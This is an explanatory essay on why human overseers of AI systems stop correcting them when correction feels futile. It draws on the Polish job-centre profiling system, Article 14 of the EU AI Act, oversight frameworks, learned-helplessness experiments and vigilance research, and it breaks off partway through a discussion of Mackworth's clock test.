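# When human overseers of AI stop intervening because intervention feels futile

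## What it means to give up on intervening

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means having a person, the overseer, watch an AI system and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Hospitals, employers, software companies and public offices rely on it as a safeguard, and the European Union has written it into law. For the safeguard to work, the overseer has to intervene by blocking an action, editing an output, reporting a fault or pressing the stop button.

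Overseers sometimes stop intervening. They may trust the system too much, be tired, or not know enough to spot its mistakes. They may also see a mistake clearly and let it pass because their earlier corrections seemed to change nothing. Perceived futility is the belief that intervening will not change the outcome, and it can be true or false. Few researchers have measured this belief directly in people who oversee AI. Most of the relevant evidence comes from laboratory work on helplessness and attention, and from studies of people in monitoring jobs.

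### A clerk with the final say

Between 2014 and 2019, every public employment office in Poland had to use a computerised profiling system, according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*. A clerk registered each unemployed person, then interviewed them and matched their answers to fixed options on screen, including 22 for the main obstacle to returning to work. The system computed a score from 24 data points and assigned the person to one of three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About two thirds of people were in the second profile, where the offices spent most of their money. Around 30% were in the third, with problems such as chronic illness, disability or addiction, and in practice the offices had little to offer them.

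The ministry had meant the score as advice, and clerks could override it, which means intervening to replace the system's decision with their own. They did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early statistics cited in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. This was mainly because they lacked time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. Blind trust is a poor explanation for the low rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their day-to-day work and 80% wanted it changed, although these answers came from offices rather than individual clerks.

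AlgorithmWatch does not list a belief that overrides were pointless among the clerks' reasons. The clerks might have had some grounds for believing this, since moving a person to a better profile does not create a training place if the office has no money for one.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with people in roughly the clerk's position. (A fixed scoring rule like the Polish one may be too simple to count as AI in the Act's sense, but the job is the same.) It covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many uses of AI in hiring, public benefits and medical devices. The duties fall on organisations and not on the overseer. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides the system must supply it in such a way that overseers can do five things, as far as appropriate and proportionate. They must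 be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

A separate provision, Article 26, obliges the organisation that uses the system to give its overseers competence, training, authority and support.

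None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law published in July 2026, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Most systems in use before the date that applies to them are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems meant for public authorities, such as job centres, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

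Automation bias is the only psychological hazard that Article 14 names. The article covers the power to reverse an output, but it does not mention whether the reversal has to last or whether the overseer has to learn what happened to it. A provider could build a working override button into a system that recomputes every decision overnight. The article's first paragraph does require that people can *effectively* oversee the system, and a court might well find that an override that is lost by morning is not effective, but the Act leaves open what "effective" means.

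### Where futility enters

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. It defines effective oversight by four conditions that a person needs to meet in order to do that.

Sterz and colleagues consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions, each to a degree that suits the context. Causal power means being able to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the risk is and what an intervention would do about it. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. A severely sleep-deprived overseer lacks it, and so does someone whose job is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander.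 Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility, so on their account a person with no causal power over a harm is not responsible for preventing it, even if preventing it is part of their job.

The Polish clerk had causal power over the profile, at least formally, but little epistemic access, because there was no time to look into a case. A clerk who expects trouble from a supervisor for every override also has conflicting intentions.

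Intervention is truly futile when the overseer lacks causal power. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", which only seem to let a person influence the system. Their examples are stop buttons that malfunction and workplaces that disregard the human's actions by default. They distinguish these from options that are real but unattractive. An override that requires an hour of paperwork is unattractive, but one that no one downstream ever acts on is a pseudo-option, even if it takes one click.

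The *belief* that intervening is futile is harder to place. Sterz and colleagues list exhaustion, automation bias, role conflicts and time pressure among the things that inhibit oversight, but not this belief. The nearest entry is motivation, which depends partly on how much the result seems to matter. They count it as a support for epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Losing the fourth condition, causal power, could therefore weaken the other three, because an overseer who notices the loss may become less motivated, and then stop looking closely or caring much. This is a conjecture, and Sterz and colleagues say that tracing how such factors affect the conditions will need considerable empirical research.

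A later framework, in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), splits causal power more finely into two preconditions for intervening. Oversight capability is whether the overseer is able to act, which depends on authority, skill, willingness, a correct grasp of the situation and coordination with others. Intervention feasibility is whether an action is available, applicable and addresses the risk in the situation at hand. Suppose a radiologist has the authority and skill to correct an AI-drafted report on a head scan, but the hospital's software regenerates the report from the AI's output before the surgeon opens it. The radiologist has oversight capability, but more of it would not help because the correction does not address the risk.

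Classifying willingness as part of capability could mislead an assessor. An overseer who has stopped correcting the system because corrections don't last will look unwilling, and the assessor may prescribe training or encouragement when the fault is in the software.

Gaube and colleagues also separate layers of oversight. The radiologist works in real time on one patient's report, while developers work on the whole system, and only they can retrain it. A correction can therefore fix today's report without preventing the same error in the next thousand scans. Whether intervening works depends on which outcome the overseer wants. A radiologist who cares about those later scans may feel useless while doing today's job well.

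In the framework, oversight is a control loop: the overseer monitors, assesses the risk, decides, intervenes, and then adjusts based on feedback about what the intervention did. Without that feedback, the overseer has to guess. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of human control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar. The seminar's participants also made up dystopian television plots, which Langer, Dachselt and colleagues record in *Challenges of Human Oversight*. One plot is about Otto, a border agent whose role AI has reduced to a formality. New oversight rules are supposed to keep humans responsible, but Otto feels powerless and resorts to workarounds. The story is fictional and shows only that specialists were already aware of the problem.

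### Measuring the difference a correction makes

Whether an intervention works is a question about two numbers. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, looking back on the animal experiments that first manipulated control over electric shocks, define contingency by the probability of an outcome if one acts and its probability if one does not. If the two are equal for everything one could do, one has no control over the outcome. The difference between them gives the size of the effect:

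contingency = P(outcome if one acts) − P(outcome if one does not act)

A value of 1 is complete control and 0 is none. A negative value means that acting makes the outcome less likely.

Suppose an overseer corrects 100 errors in a system's records. The system accepts 90 of the corrections and displays a confirmation for each. Over the next month, nightly updates undo 80 of those, leaving 10 in place. Meanwhile, the overseer leaves 100 similar errors alone, and the same updates happen to fix 8 of them.

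The outcome that matters is that the error stays fixed. This happens in 10 of 100 cases with a correction and 8 of 100 without one, so the contingency is 0.10 − 0.08 = 0.02, although the system accepted 90% of the corrections. The overseer therefore makes fifty corrections for each additional lasting fix, which takes more than four hours at five minutes per correction. If all 90 accepted corrections had lasted, the contingency would have been 0.82.

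The acceptance rate is misleading because acceptance is the wrong outcome to measure. The share of corrections that last, here 10%, is a much better measure, but it still overstates the overseer's effect because most of those errors would have been fixed anyway. The overstatement can be much larger when the share is high. Suppose 95 of 100 corrections last, but some other check also fixes 95 of 100 errors that the overseer leaves alone. The contingency is then zero, although nothing has gone wrong. This overseer is redundant rather than powerless, which is much less worrying for everyone else.

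An overseer can't easily learn from experience how much effect correcting has. Overseers see the confirmations on the screen, but they usually don't see what happens to the errors they leave alone. They also choose what to correct, probably starting with the worst errors, so the two groups can't be compared fairly unless somebody chooses at random which errors to correct. The samples are also small. With 100 cases in each group, a gap of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.04, so even an overseer who kept careful records could not tell this system from one where correcting had no effect.

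### When giving up is a mistake and when it isn't

Overseers' behavior depends on whether they believe intervening affects the outcome, and that belief can be wrong. Combining what they believe with what is true gives four cases.

| | The overseer believes that correcting works | The overseer believes that correcting is pointless |
|---|---|---|
| **Correcting works** | Justified engagement | Mistaken futility |
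| **Correcting changes almost nothing** | Illusion of control | Accurate futility |

The overseer in the made-up case, who counts 90 confirmations, has an illusion of control. People in this position keep working, which makes the problem hard to spot from outside. Their activity doesn't prove that the oversight is effective. Sterz and colleagues mention, for example, that badly designed jobs can lead people to overwrite outputs just to feel needed.

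Mistaken futility can arise wherever corrections work slowly or out of sight. Suppose the developers use corrections to retrain a model every three months. Until then, the same error comes back each morning, and the overseer reasonably but wrongly concludes that nobody is listening. The mistake is hard to discover because a person who has stopped correcting gathers no new evidence about whether correcting works. In the made-up case, an overseer who had accurately judged corrections to be futile would become mistaken once the organisation repaired the nightly updates, and would have no way of noticing.

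In a case of accurate futility, stopping can be reasonable. As a rough rule, an intervention is worth making when its contingency, multiplied by the harm it would prevent, outweighs the time and effort it takes. At a contingency of 0.02, five minutes is too long to spend on a misspelt street name but worth spending on a missed brain haemorrhage. However, even a correction that does not last may leave a record that an auditor can use later, and a manager who sees the override rate fall may conclude that the system has improved. A sensible overseer might stop correcting individual outputs and report the broken update instead, if anyone acts on such reports. Telling the overseer to try harder would not reduce the errors, and if it persuaded them, it would replace accurate futility with the illusion of control.

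### Doubting oneself and doubting the system

People who give up might say "there's no point" for either of two reasons, which Bandura (1982) separates in *Self efficacy mechanism in human agency*. They may seriously doubt that they can do what the task requires, or they may be sure of their ability but expect an unresponsive, biased or punitive environment to give them nothing for it. Self-doubt calls for building skill and confidence, while an unrewarding environment needs to be changed so that people benefit from the competence they already have.

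Perceived futility is the second kind of belief because it concerns outcomes. An overseer who thinks "I'd only make it worse" has the first kind and needs different help.

Bandura then predicts what each combination of the two beliefs leads to. Confident people act when their environment is responsive. When it is unresponsive, they increase their efforts, protest, try to change the system, and eventually leave if they have somewhere better to go. People who doubt themselves and see that nobody else gets results either become apathetic and resigned. Those who doubt themselves but watch others like them succeed blame themselves and become despondent.

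If this applies to overseers, silence is only one sign of futility, and perhaps a late one. Skilled overseers whose corrections have no effect would first complain, escalate or ask for a transfer. If the most confident then leave, those who remain will disproportionately be people who have given up. However, Bandura proposed the scheme as theory, and the studies supporting its predictions about protest concern political activists, who choose their cause. Their findings may not apply to overseers who just want to get through the shift.

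Bandura adds that people can most easily hold one of the two beliefs without the other when rewards depend only loosely on performance, as when a worker gets fixed pay for meeting a quota and nothing extra for exceeding it. Many oversight jobs are presumably like this, since a clerk's pay does not depend on whether an override lasts. Elsewhere Bandura observes that long delays between action and noticeable results discourage many campaigners for social change, even when change eventually comes. An overseer waiting for a model to be retrained has the same problem on a smaller scale.

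### Five reasons for the same low number

An override rate of 1% may be exactly right if the system is wrong 1% of the time. The rate means little without a count of the system's errors. No such count exists for Poland, though the state audit office found that the scoring could lead to discrimination. Suppose a careful check shows that 10 of every 100 outputs are wrong, and the overseer overrides only one of them, so nine errors get through. At least five different kinds of overseer would produce that result.

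| Cause | Why the nine errors get through | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived futility | The overseer sees them and expects a correction to change nothing | Overrides rise once the overseer can see corrections last, with workload and risk of blame unchanged |
| Automation complacency | The overseer trusts the system and checks little | The overseer confidently rates unchecked outputs as correct, and resumes checking after seeing the system fail |
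| Approval fatigue | The overseer accepts out of habit after a great many requests | Overrides fall as requests pile up, and recover when there are fewer |
| Lack of skill | The overseer looks and cannot tell that the output is wrong | With ample time and nothing at stake, the overseer still misses planted errors |
| Fear of punishment | The overseer sees them and expects blame for overriding | Overrides rise when the overseer can make them anonymously |

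The most informative single step for finding out why overseers have stopped intervening is to plant known errors and ask for a private verdict that has no consequences. Overseers who are afraid, or who think correcting is futile, will tend to identify the errors, while those who are complacent, fatigued or unskilled will tend to miss them. The override rate alone does not show which reason applies. Users of a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs software, might approve 97% of its permission requests for any of these five reasons, or because 97% of the requests were fine.

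Fear and futility are easy to confuse because in both cases the overseer knows about the error and says nothing. But a frightened overseer may hold back because they expect an override to work and be noticed. Sterz and colleagues give the example of people who must file a report after each override and expect to have no good explanation for it. Removing the reporting rule should help them, but it should do little for an overseer who expects the system to restore its original answer anyway.

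Complacency differs from both because it is a belief about the system's accuracy. It often starts out sensibly, since it is rational, as Sterz and colleagues note, to turn to other tasks when a system works reliably. If nothing bad follows for some time, the habit can become what the psychologists Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

Lack of time, the main reason in Poland, produces the same low number and doesn't fit neatly into any of the five rows. It looks most like approval fatigue, because a lighter caseload should relieve both. But a clerk who was only rushed should improve as soon as the caseload drops, while one who has formed a habit of accepting without reading may keep doing so.

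One cause can also lead to another, which makes them harder to tell apart. An overseer who has concluded that corrections are pointless has little reason to keep reading the outputs, and after a year of not reading them may no longer be able to spot the errors. The overseer would then miss planted errors in the private test, and an assessor would record complacency or lack of skill. The order of events could still identify futility as the original cause, if the overseer was catching errors, the system kept undoing the corrections, and the checking fell off only afterwards. To see that order, an organisation needs records of which corrections lasted, going back to before the overseer stopped making them.

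## Experiments on learned helplessness

An overseer whose corrections keep failing has good reason to stop making them. It would be more worrying if the overseer stayed passive after somebody repaired the system, or became passive with another system where corrections had always worked. Experiments on learned helplessness are about this carry-over. Learned helplessness is passivity that follows bad events one could not control but does not follow identical events one could control. The comparison is essential because bad events can wear people down even when they can control them.

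### Three groups of dogs

Researchers discovered learned helplessness by accident. As Baratta and colleagues recount, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania gave dogs 64 electric shocks that the animals could not control, each paired with a tone. Most of the dogs later failed to learn to escape shock in a different apparatus, where they only had to jump over a barrier. The lack of control might have made them passive, but so might the shocks themselves.

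Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, separated these explanations with 24 dogs in three groups of eight. On the first day, each dog in the escape group hung in a cloth hammock with a panel on either side of its head. It received 64 shocks to its hind feet, about 90 seconds apart and without warning. Pressing a panel ended the shock, which otherwise lasted 30 seconds. Dogs in the yoked group hung in the same hammock and received the same number of shocks, but their panels did nothing. Each of their shocks lasted as long as the escape group's average at that point in the session. The yoked dogs typically stopped pressing after about 30 shocks. The last eight dogs received no shocks that day.

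(Later descriptions, including the one by Baratta and colleagues, pair each yoked dog with a single partner. The 1967 experiment matched averages, so the two groups received equal amounts of shock overall but not dog by dog.)

A day later, every dog went into a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a shoulder-high barrier. In each of ten trials, the lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock came through the floor. The shock lasted until the dog jumped across, or for 50 seconds if it never did.

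| Group | Average time to jump | Average failures to escape, out of 10 | Dogs that failed at least 9 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could stop the earlier shocks | 27.0 seconds | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Had no earlier shocks | 25.9 seconds | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |
| Could not stop the earlier shocks | 48.2 seconds | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |

The dogs that could stop the shocks received as much shock as the dogs that became passive, but they did as well as dogs that had never been shocked. The two shocked groups differed only in whether pressing a panel stopped the shocks. This is evidence that pain, exhaustion or getting used to shock did not cause the passivity, since any of these should have affected both groups.

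The comparison is slightly flawed because Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group for never learning to press the panels, but had no equivalent way to remove slow learners from the yoked group. One of the dropped dogs later escaped normally in the shuttle box, and the other was too ill to test. A more serious worry was that the yoked dogs had learned a physical habit, such as holding still, that interfered with jumping. But an earlier experiment had produced the same passivity in dogs paralysed with curare during the shocks, and those dogs could not have practised any movement.

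*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) reports that between 1965 and 1969, the two researchers and their colleagues studied about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. Around two thirds never learned to escape, compared with about 5% of dogs with no earlier shock. The rest behaved normally, with no intermediate cases. A helpless dog would run around frantically for half a minute on the first trial, then lie down and whine. Some of these dogs jumped the barrier once and ended the shock, but on the next trial they lay there again. Dogs with no history of inescapable shock usually learned to escape after one successful jump.

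Maier and Seligman concluded that uncontrollable events impair learning by making an animal try less and by making it slower to notice when trying has worked. The slow noticing would be the harder problem in an overseer. A repaired system could accept several corrections in a row, and the overseer might attribute each success to chance.

### Success before failure

Seligman and Maier then tested whether earlier success at escaping shock protects a dog from helplessness. Nine dogs began with ten trials in the shuttle box, where jumping ended the shock. On the second day they received 64 inescapable shocks in the hammock, and on the third they returned to the shuttle box. Nine other dogs received the inescapable shocks without the earlier training. These untrained dogs failed to escape far more often throughout their 40 trials. The trained dogs escaped about as well as nine dogs that had the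 same training and no inescapable shocks.

The training might have helped only because the dogs already knew the box, so Seligman and Maier tested nine more dogs. On the first day, these dogs received shocks in the same box, but the shocks ended on a schedule, whatever the dogs did. This experience did not protect them. The protection, which Seligman and Maier called immunization, came from having control over the shocks, and ten trials with control were enough to produce it.

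The trained dogs also pressed the panels in the hammock more often than the other dogs did, even though the panels were useless. An immunized overseer might likewise keep correcting a system that ignores corrections. This would waste effort, but the overseer would still be trying if the system later began to accept corrections.

In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) treated dogs that were already helpless by repeatedly forcing them to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs then escaped more often. The treatment makes sense if helpless animals rarely succeed on their own and learn little from the few successes they have.

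### Loud noise and unsolvable problems

Experiments on humans replaced shock with noise. In *Locus of Control and Learned Helplessness*, Hiroto (1974) divided 96 students into three groups of 32. Two groups heard 30 bursts of a 110-decibel tone through earphones, after a recorded voice told them they could do something to stop it. Pressing a red button ended the tone for one group but did nothing for the other. The third group skipped this stage.

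All the students then used a second device, a long box with a sliding knob. Moving the knob to one end stopped the tone on one trial, and moving it to the opposite end stopped it on the next. Students whose earlier button had done nothing failed to stop the tone on more than half of the 18 trials. The failure rate was 13% for students whose button had worked and 11% for those who had heard no noise earlier.

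Before the knob task, Hiroto also told half the students in each group that the result depended on their skill, and told the other half that it was a guessing game whose solution the experimenter controlled. A warning light came on five seconds before each tone, so a quick student could prevent the noise. Students who believed they were guessing did this on 3.2 of the 18 trials, compared with 6.1 for those who believed that skill mattered. The instructions had no significant effect on how often students failed to stop a tone once it had started, but the useless button had a large effect. Telling people that they lack control seems to make them slower to act, but in this experiment it did less damage than letting them try and fail.

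A personality questionnaire predicted similar differences. Hiroto had picked students with extreme views on whether events depended on their own actions or on luck and other people. Those who attributed events to luck prevented about half as many tones as the rest. They also gave up on the useless button sooner, after a median of 5.5 presses, compared with 21 for the others.

The noise stage had a flaw. Students with the useless button heard five seconds of tone per trial, while those with the working button cut it to 1.4 seconds on average. Both groups rated the noise as equally unpleasant, but the longer exposure could still have had an effect. Hiroto and Seligman (1975), in *Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, removed this problem by giving matched students the same durations of tone. They also tested how broadly the effect generalizes, in four experiments with 24 students each.

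In two of the experiments, students first heard 45 tones that they either could or could not stop with a button. In the other two, they saw a series of patterned cards and tried to work out which feature, such as a square border, the experimenter had chosen as correct. In the unsolvable version, no feature was correct, and the experimenter said "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed list. The later test was either the sliding knob or 20 anagrams whose letters were all scrambled in the same order.

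| First stage | Later test | Students who had no control at first, compared with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sliding knob | Took longer to learn to stop the noise |
| Card problems | Sliding knob | Took longer to learn to stop the noise and failed more often |
| Noise | Anagrams | Solved fewer and took longer, but were not significantly later in spotting the pattern |
| Card problems | Anagrams | No significant difference |

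Hiroto and Seligman then repeated the test of card problems followed by anagrams, which had found no effect, with 24 new students and four unsolvable card problems instead of three. This time, the students given the unsolvable problems did worse on the anagrams. This is weak support for the theory because they added the fourth problem after a null result. Still, noise had impaired performance on the anagrams and card problems had impaired performance with the knob, and a motor habit could not explain either result.

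Another group of students heard the same tones with no way of stopping them, but nobody told them to try. They had no more control than the students with the useless button, yet they did well on the later tests. This suggests that the students had to be told they could stop the noise, and then fail, to show the effect, and that lack of control alone was not enough. Overseers are in a similar position when their employer makes them responsible for correcting a system that discards their corrections.

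Distrust may also help explain these results. Before the sliding knob, the same experimenter, in the same room, told the students for a second time that they could do something to stop the tone. The first assurance had been false for the useless-button group, so some of these students may have sat through the noise because they no longer believed what they were told. Distrust is unlikely to be the full explanation, because on a seven-point scale the group leaned slightly towards agreeing both that the button problem was unsolvable and that they personally could not solve it. But it would matter at work, where an announcement that "corrections now last" often comes from the same management that promised it the first time.

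The students who had been given no control also reported trying as hard as everyone else. If this is accurate, their poor anagram scores reflect trouble thinking more than a decision to quit, and only the failures at the sliding knob look much like the dogs' passivity.

### Mixed results, and trying harder first

The early human findings were uneven. Miller and Seligman (1975), in *Depression and Learned Helplessness in Man*, counted seven studies that tried to reproduce the animal results. They judged three convincing, two mixed, and two hard to interpret because of their methods. In their own experiment with 48 students, unstoppable noise again slowed people down on anagrams, but only those who were not depressed. Depressed students did badly even without noise, and the unstoppable noise did not make them worse. With eight students in each group, only a large effect would have shown up.

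The results may be uneven partly because failure can make people try harder. The psychologists Camille Wortman and Jack Brehm proposed in 1975 that people who expect to have control react to losing it with anger and extra effort, a response called reactance. Repeated failure weakens that expectation, and once people are convinced that nothing works, they stop trying. A little failure should therefore improve performance and more should impair it, so experiments that expose people to different amounts of failure could easily produce opposite results.

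*Reactance and helplessness following exposure to unsolvable problems* gives some support to this idea. Students attempted zero, one or four unsolvable problems, and the analysis compared those who tend to blame themselves when things go wrong with those who tend to blame circumstances. After one problem, the self-blamers were more frustrated and hostile than the others, and did better on the next task. After four, they felt more incompetent and their performance dropped. However, the sociologist Thoits describes the experimental evidence as inconsistent on whether uncontrollable stress leads people to give up or try harder.

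If overseers behave this way, the number of corrections could rise in the first weeks after a system starts discarding them. A manager who looked only at that number would think the overseer was unusually diligent. This rise would fit Bandura's prediction that confident people first fight an unresponsive environment, but neither idea predicts how many discarded corrections it takes before effort falls. Experiments with one and four unsolvable puzzles are too brief to estimate that number for a job that lasts for years.

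### How people explain the failure

In *Learned Helplessness in Humans*, Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale (1978) revised the theory to include how people explain why nothing they do works. People's explanations shape what they expect in future, and according to the revised theory, this expectation makes them passive.

Abramson and colleagues sort people's explanations for their helplessness along three dimensions. People may blame something about themselves, or think that anyone in their place would have failed. They may also see the cause as lasting or temporary, and as affecting many areas of life or only the task at hand. A student who fails despite tutoring, while classmates pass, concludes "I'm stupid". A father who cannot save his child from an incurable disease knows that nobody else could have done it. Both may stop trying, but Abramson and colleagues expect only the student to lose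 self-esteem.

Overseers could explain the same lost correction in different ways. One who thinks the nightly update overwrites corrections is likely to stop correcting that system until the update is fixed, but to keep correcting others. One who thinks nobody in the organisation listens to reviewers is likely to give up much more widely, because that belief applies to every system there. One who blames an outage that week is likely to start again on Monday.

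The theory also explains why experimenters tell participants afterwards that the problems were unsolvable. This should replace an explanation like "I'm stupid" with one that applies only to the experiment, so that the passivity doesn't continue after it ends. An employer could similarly tell overseers exactly which fault had erased their corrections. Otherwise, overseers have to come up with their own explanation, which may cover more situations than the fault affects.

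It is less clear whether blaming the system protects people from passivity. Klein, Fencil-Morse and Seligman (1976), in *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure*, found that depressed students did strikingly better on anagrams when they attributed an earlier failure to the difficulty of the problems. They concluded that failure impairs people only if it lowers their belief in their own competence. Two years later, Abramson and colleagues argued that expecting one's actions to fail is sufficient for passivity, whoever is to blame. (Seligman was an author of both papers.)

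If the 1976 conclusion is right, overseers who think "the system ignores everyone" should recover easily when they move to a better system, but under the 1978 theory they could stay passive if they saw the cause as lasting and widespread. The 1978 theory seems more plausible for overseers, because the improvement in the earlier study was in depressed students, who may have had more self-blame to lose. However, a series of articles challenged the theory by questioning whether people need to notice their lack of control, or explain it at all, for the effects to appear. *Cognitions, affect, and behavior following uncontrollable outcomes* (Silver, Wortman and Klos, 1982) assessed this challenge by examining the methods of those studies and of the traditional ones.

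### Passivity as the default

Maier and Seligman had assumed that the yoked dogs learned that their actions made no difference, and that the other dogs had nothing special to learn. Later work on rats persuaded them that the reverse was true. According to Baratta and colleagues, prolonged bad events produce passivity by themselves, and an animal that can stop the events learns that it has control, which prevents the passivity.

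The rat experiments follow the same three-group design. One rat can end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel with its front paws. A second, yoked rat receives an identical shock, but turning its wheel has no effect. A third rat receives no shock. Inescapable shock strongly activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. These cells release serotonin, a chemical messenger, into regions that govern fear and escape. When researchers disabled the cells, rats given inescapable shock did not later become passive. Activating the cells with a drug made rats passive even without a shock.

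This brainstem structure has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat, and it does not receive the information about movement and sensation that it would need to detect whether turning a wheel had ended a shock. According to Baratta and colleagues, the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects control and then dampens the brainstem's response. When a rat has no control, the cortex does not detect any, and the response continues.

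The older theory had trouble explaining why the passivity usually disappeared within a few days, since an animal that had learned a fact about the world should remember it for longer. The newer account explains the timing, because the serotonin cells stay oversensitive for about as long as the passivity lasts. Immunization also fits this account, because learning control changes how the prefrontal cortex responds to later bad events, including ones the animal cannot control.

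The reversal weakens the case that lost corrections make overseers helpless. Under the original theory, learning that one's actions make no difference was harmful in itself, and Seligman and Maier expected the same effect even from food that arrived whatever an animal did. If passivity instead comes from prolonged distress, a correction that quietly disappears from a database may not be distressing enough to produce it.

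However, the reversal also makes early success more important. If control has to be learned, new overseers need to see their own corrections work, preferably before they meet a system that doesn't respond to them. Sparing them from failure is not enough. The closest evidence for this is still from dogs and rats, and most of the rats were male. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) propose, as a hypothesis, that training people to feel in control could make them more resilient.

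### A button nobody pressed

People may benefit from control that they never use. In experiments published in 1972, the psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer had people work through bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. They gave some participants a button that would stop the noise but asked them not to press it unless they really had to, and these participants generally didn't. Later, in quiet, those who had had the button persisted longer at unsolvable puzzles and missed fewer errors when proofreading.

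Catching errors in a text is close to what many overseers do, though persisting at an unsolvable puzzle is of doubtful value. The result suggests that a stop button could help overseers even on days when they have no reason to press it. But since nobody had to press the button, the benefit must have come from believing that it worked, and a dummy button might have done just as well. In 1970, Geer, Davison and Gatchel had already reduced people's stress by leading them to believe, falsely, that they controlled something unpleasant. An organisation that only wanted attentive, contented overseers could therefore give them a control that did nothing, which would make them feel better until they needed it and it failed.

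### Does the effect carry over to overseers?

To explain an overseer's silence by learned helplessness, one has to assume several things about the job that were true in the laboratory.

The dogs received electric shocks and the students heard tones of 90 or 110 decibels, which are more unpleasant than a lost correction, which is usually just annoying. The card problems are the best evidence that mere failure can have the same effect, and students rated them as more frustrating than the noise (5.3 against 3.6 out of 7). But the card problems also produced the result that needed a second attempt. The assumption is more plausible for overseers whose material is distressing, such as people who review violent videos. Even then, a lasting correction would not necessarily relieve the distress, because it comes from the videos.

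The yoked dogs had no control, whereas overseers usually have some. Contingency, the difference an action makes to the probability of an outcome, was zero for the dogs but might be 0.02 or 0.3 for an overseer. Maier and Seligman noted in 1976 that researchers had not systematically studied the many situations in which an outcome sometimes happens even if one does nothing. Overseers are in such a situation when a system's updates occasionally fix errors without their intervention. Overseers also have more options than the dogs did, and someone who has stopped correcting outputs but writes angry emails about them is not passive.

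In dogs, the effect of a single session of inescapable shock was gone after 48 hours if the dog had not been in the shuttle box in the meantime. Of the six dogs that failed in the shuttle box one day after the shock, five failed on every trial when Seligman and Maier tested them again a week later. Several sessions of inescapable shock also produced passivity that lasted at least a week. Overseers' corrections might fail every working day for a year, which seems more like the repeated sessions. But the human experiments tested people almost immediately after their failures, so they provide no evidence that passivity in people would last even a weekend.

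The most important assumption is that passivity spreads to situations where acting would work. It did in the laboratory, both when dogs moved from the hammock to the shuttle box and when students moved from the button to the knob. But Hiroto and Seligman pointed out that their students clearly saw both tasks as parts of one experiment, and that nobody knew whether the helplessness extended beyond the laboratory. An overseer might similarly see a repaired version of the same software, with the same screen and logo, as part of the old experience. Passivity towards a different employer's system would be more surprising.

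The three-group design would suit this question. One group of overseers would correct a system that keeps their corrections. Each would have a yoked partner who sees the same errors fixed at the same moments, but whose own actions have no effect. A third group would spend the time on unrelated work. Everyone would then move to a new system that contains planted errors and keeps every correction. If the yoked overseers could point out the errors in private but corrected fewer of them than the other groups, and continued to do so after several of their corrections had visibly lasted, that would be learned helplessness. If they caught up after a few successes, they had learned, correctly, that their actions had no effect on the old system.

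An overseer who stops correcting because corrections actually fail is therefore not helpless in the sense that the shuttle box tests for. The dog's passivity in the hammock was not a mistake, since nothing it did could have ended the shock. It became a mistake only in the shuttle box, where the dog could escape.

Abramson and colleagues define helplessness more broadly, as becoming passive or slow to learn because one expects to have no control, even if that expectation is correct. An overseer who is right that intervening is futile could therefore count as helpless. But this definition groups together people who need different things. An overseer whose corrections are being discarded needs a working system, while one who stays silent after the repair needs repeated proof that their own corrections now last. The dog experiments suggest that one success won't be enough.

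## Experiments on sustained attention and mental effort

Overseers have to notice an error before they can correct it, and people detect fewer rare signals the longer they keep watch. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, appears even in watchers who have no reason to feel that their work is pointless, so a drop in corrections late in a shift is weak evidence of perceived futility. But attention also depends on what people expect it to achieve. An overseer who expects corrections to fail may stop noticing errors as well as stop reporting them.

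### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and in 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began investigating why. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how Mackworth examined the operators' working conditions and then imitated them in a laboratory.

The resulting clock test, published in 1948, was extremely dull. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a six-inch pointer that moved around a plain white surface, one step per second. Now and then it skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. This happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or in half an hour according to Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock*, so at most 1% of the movements were skips.

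Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break in between. They missed far more skips after the first half-hour than during it, and their performance did not recover while they kept watching. The break restored it completely.

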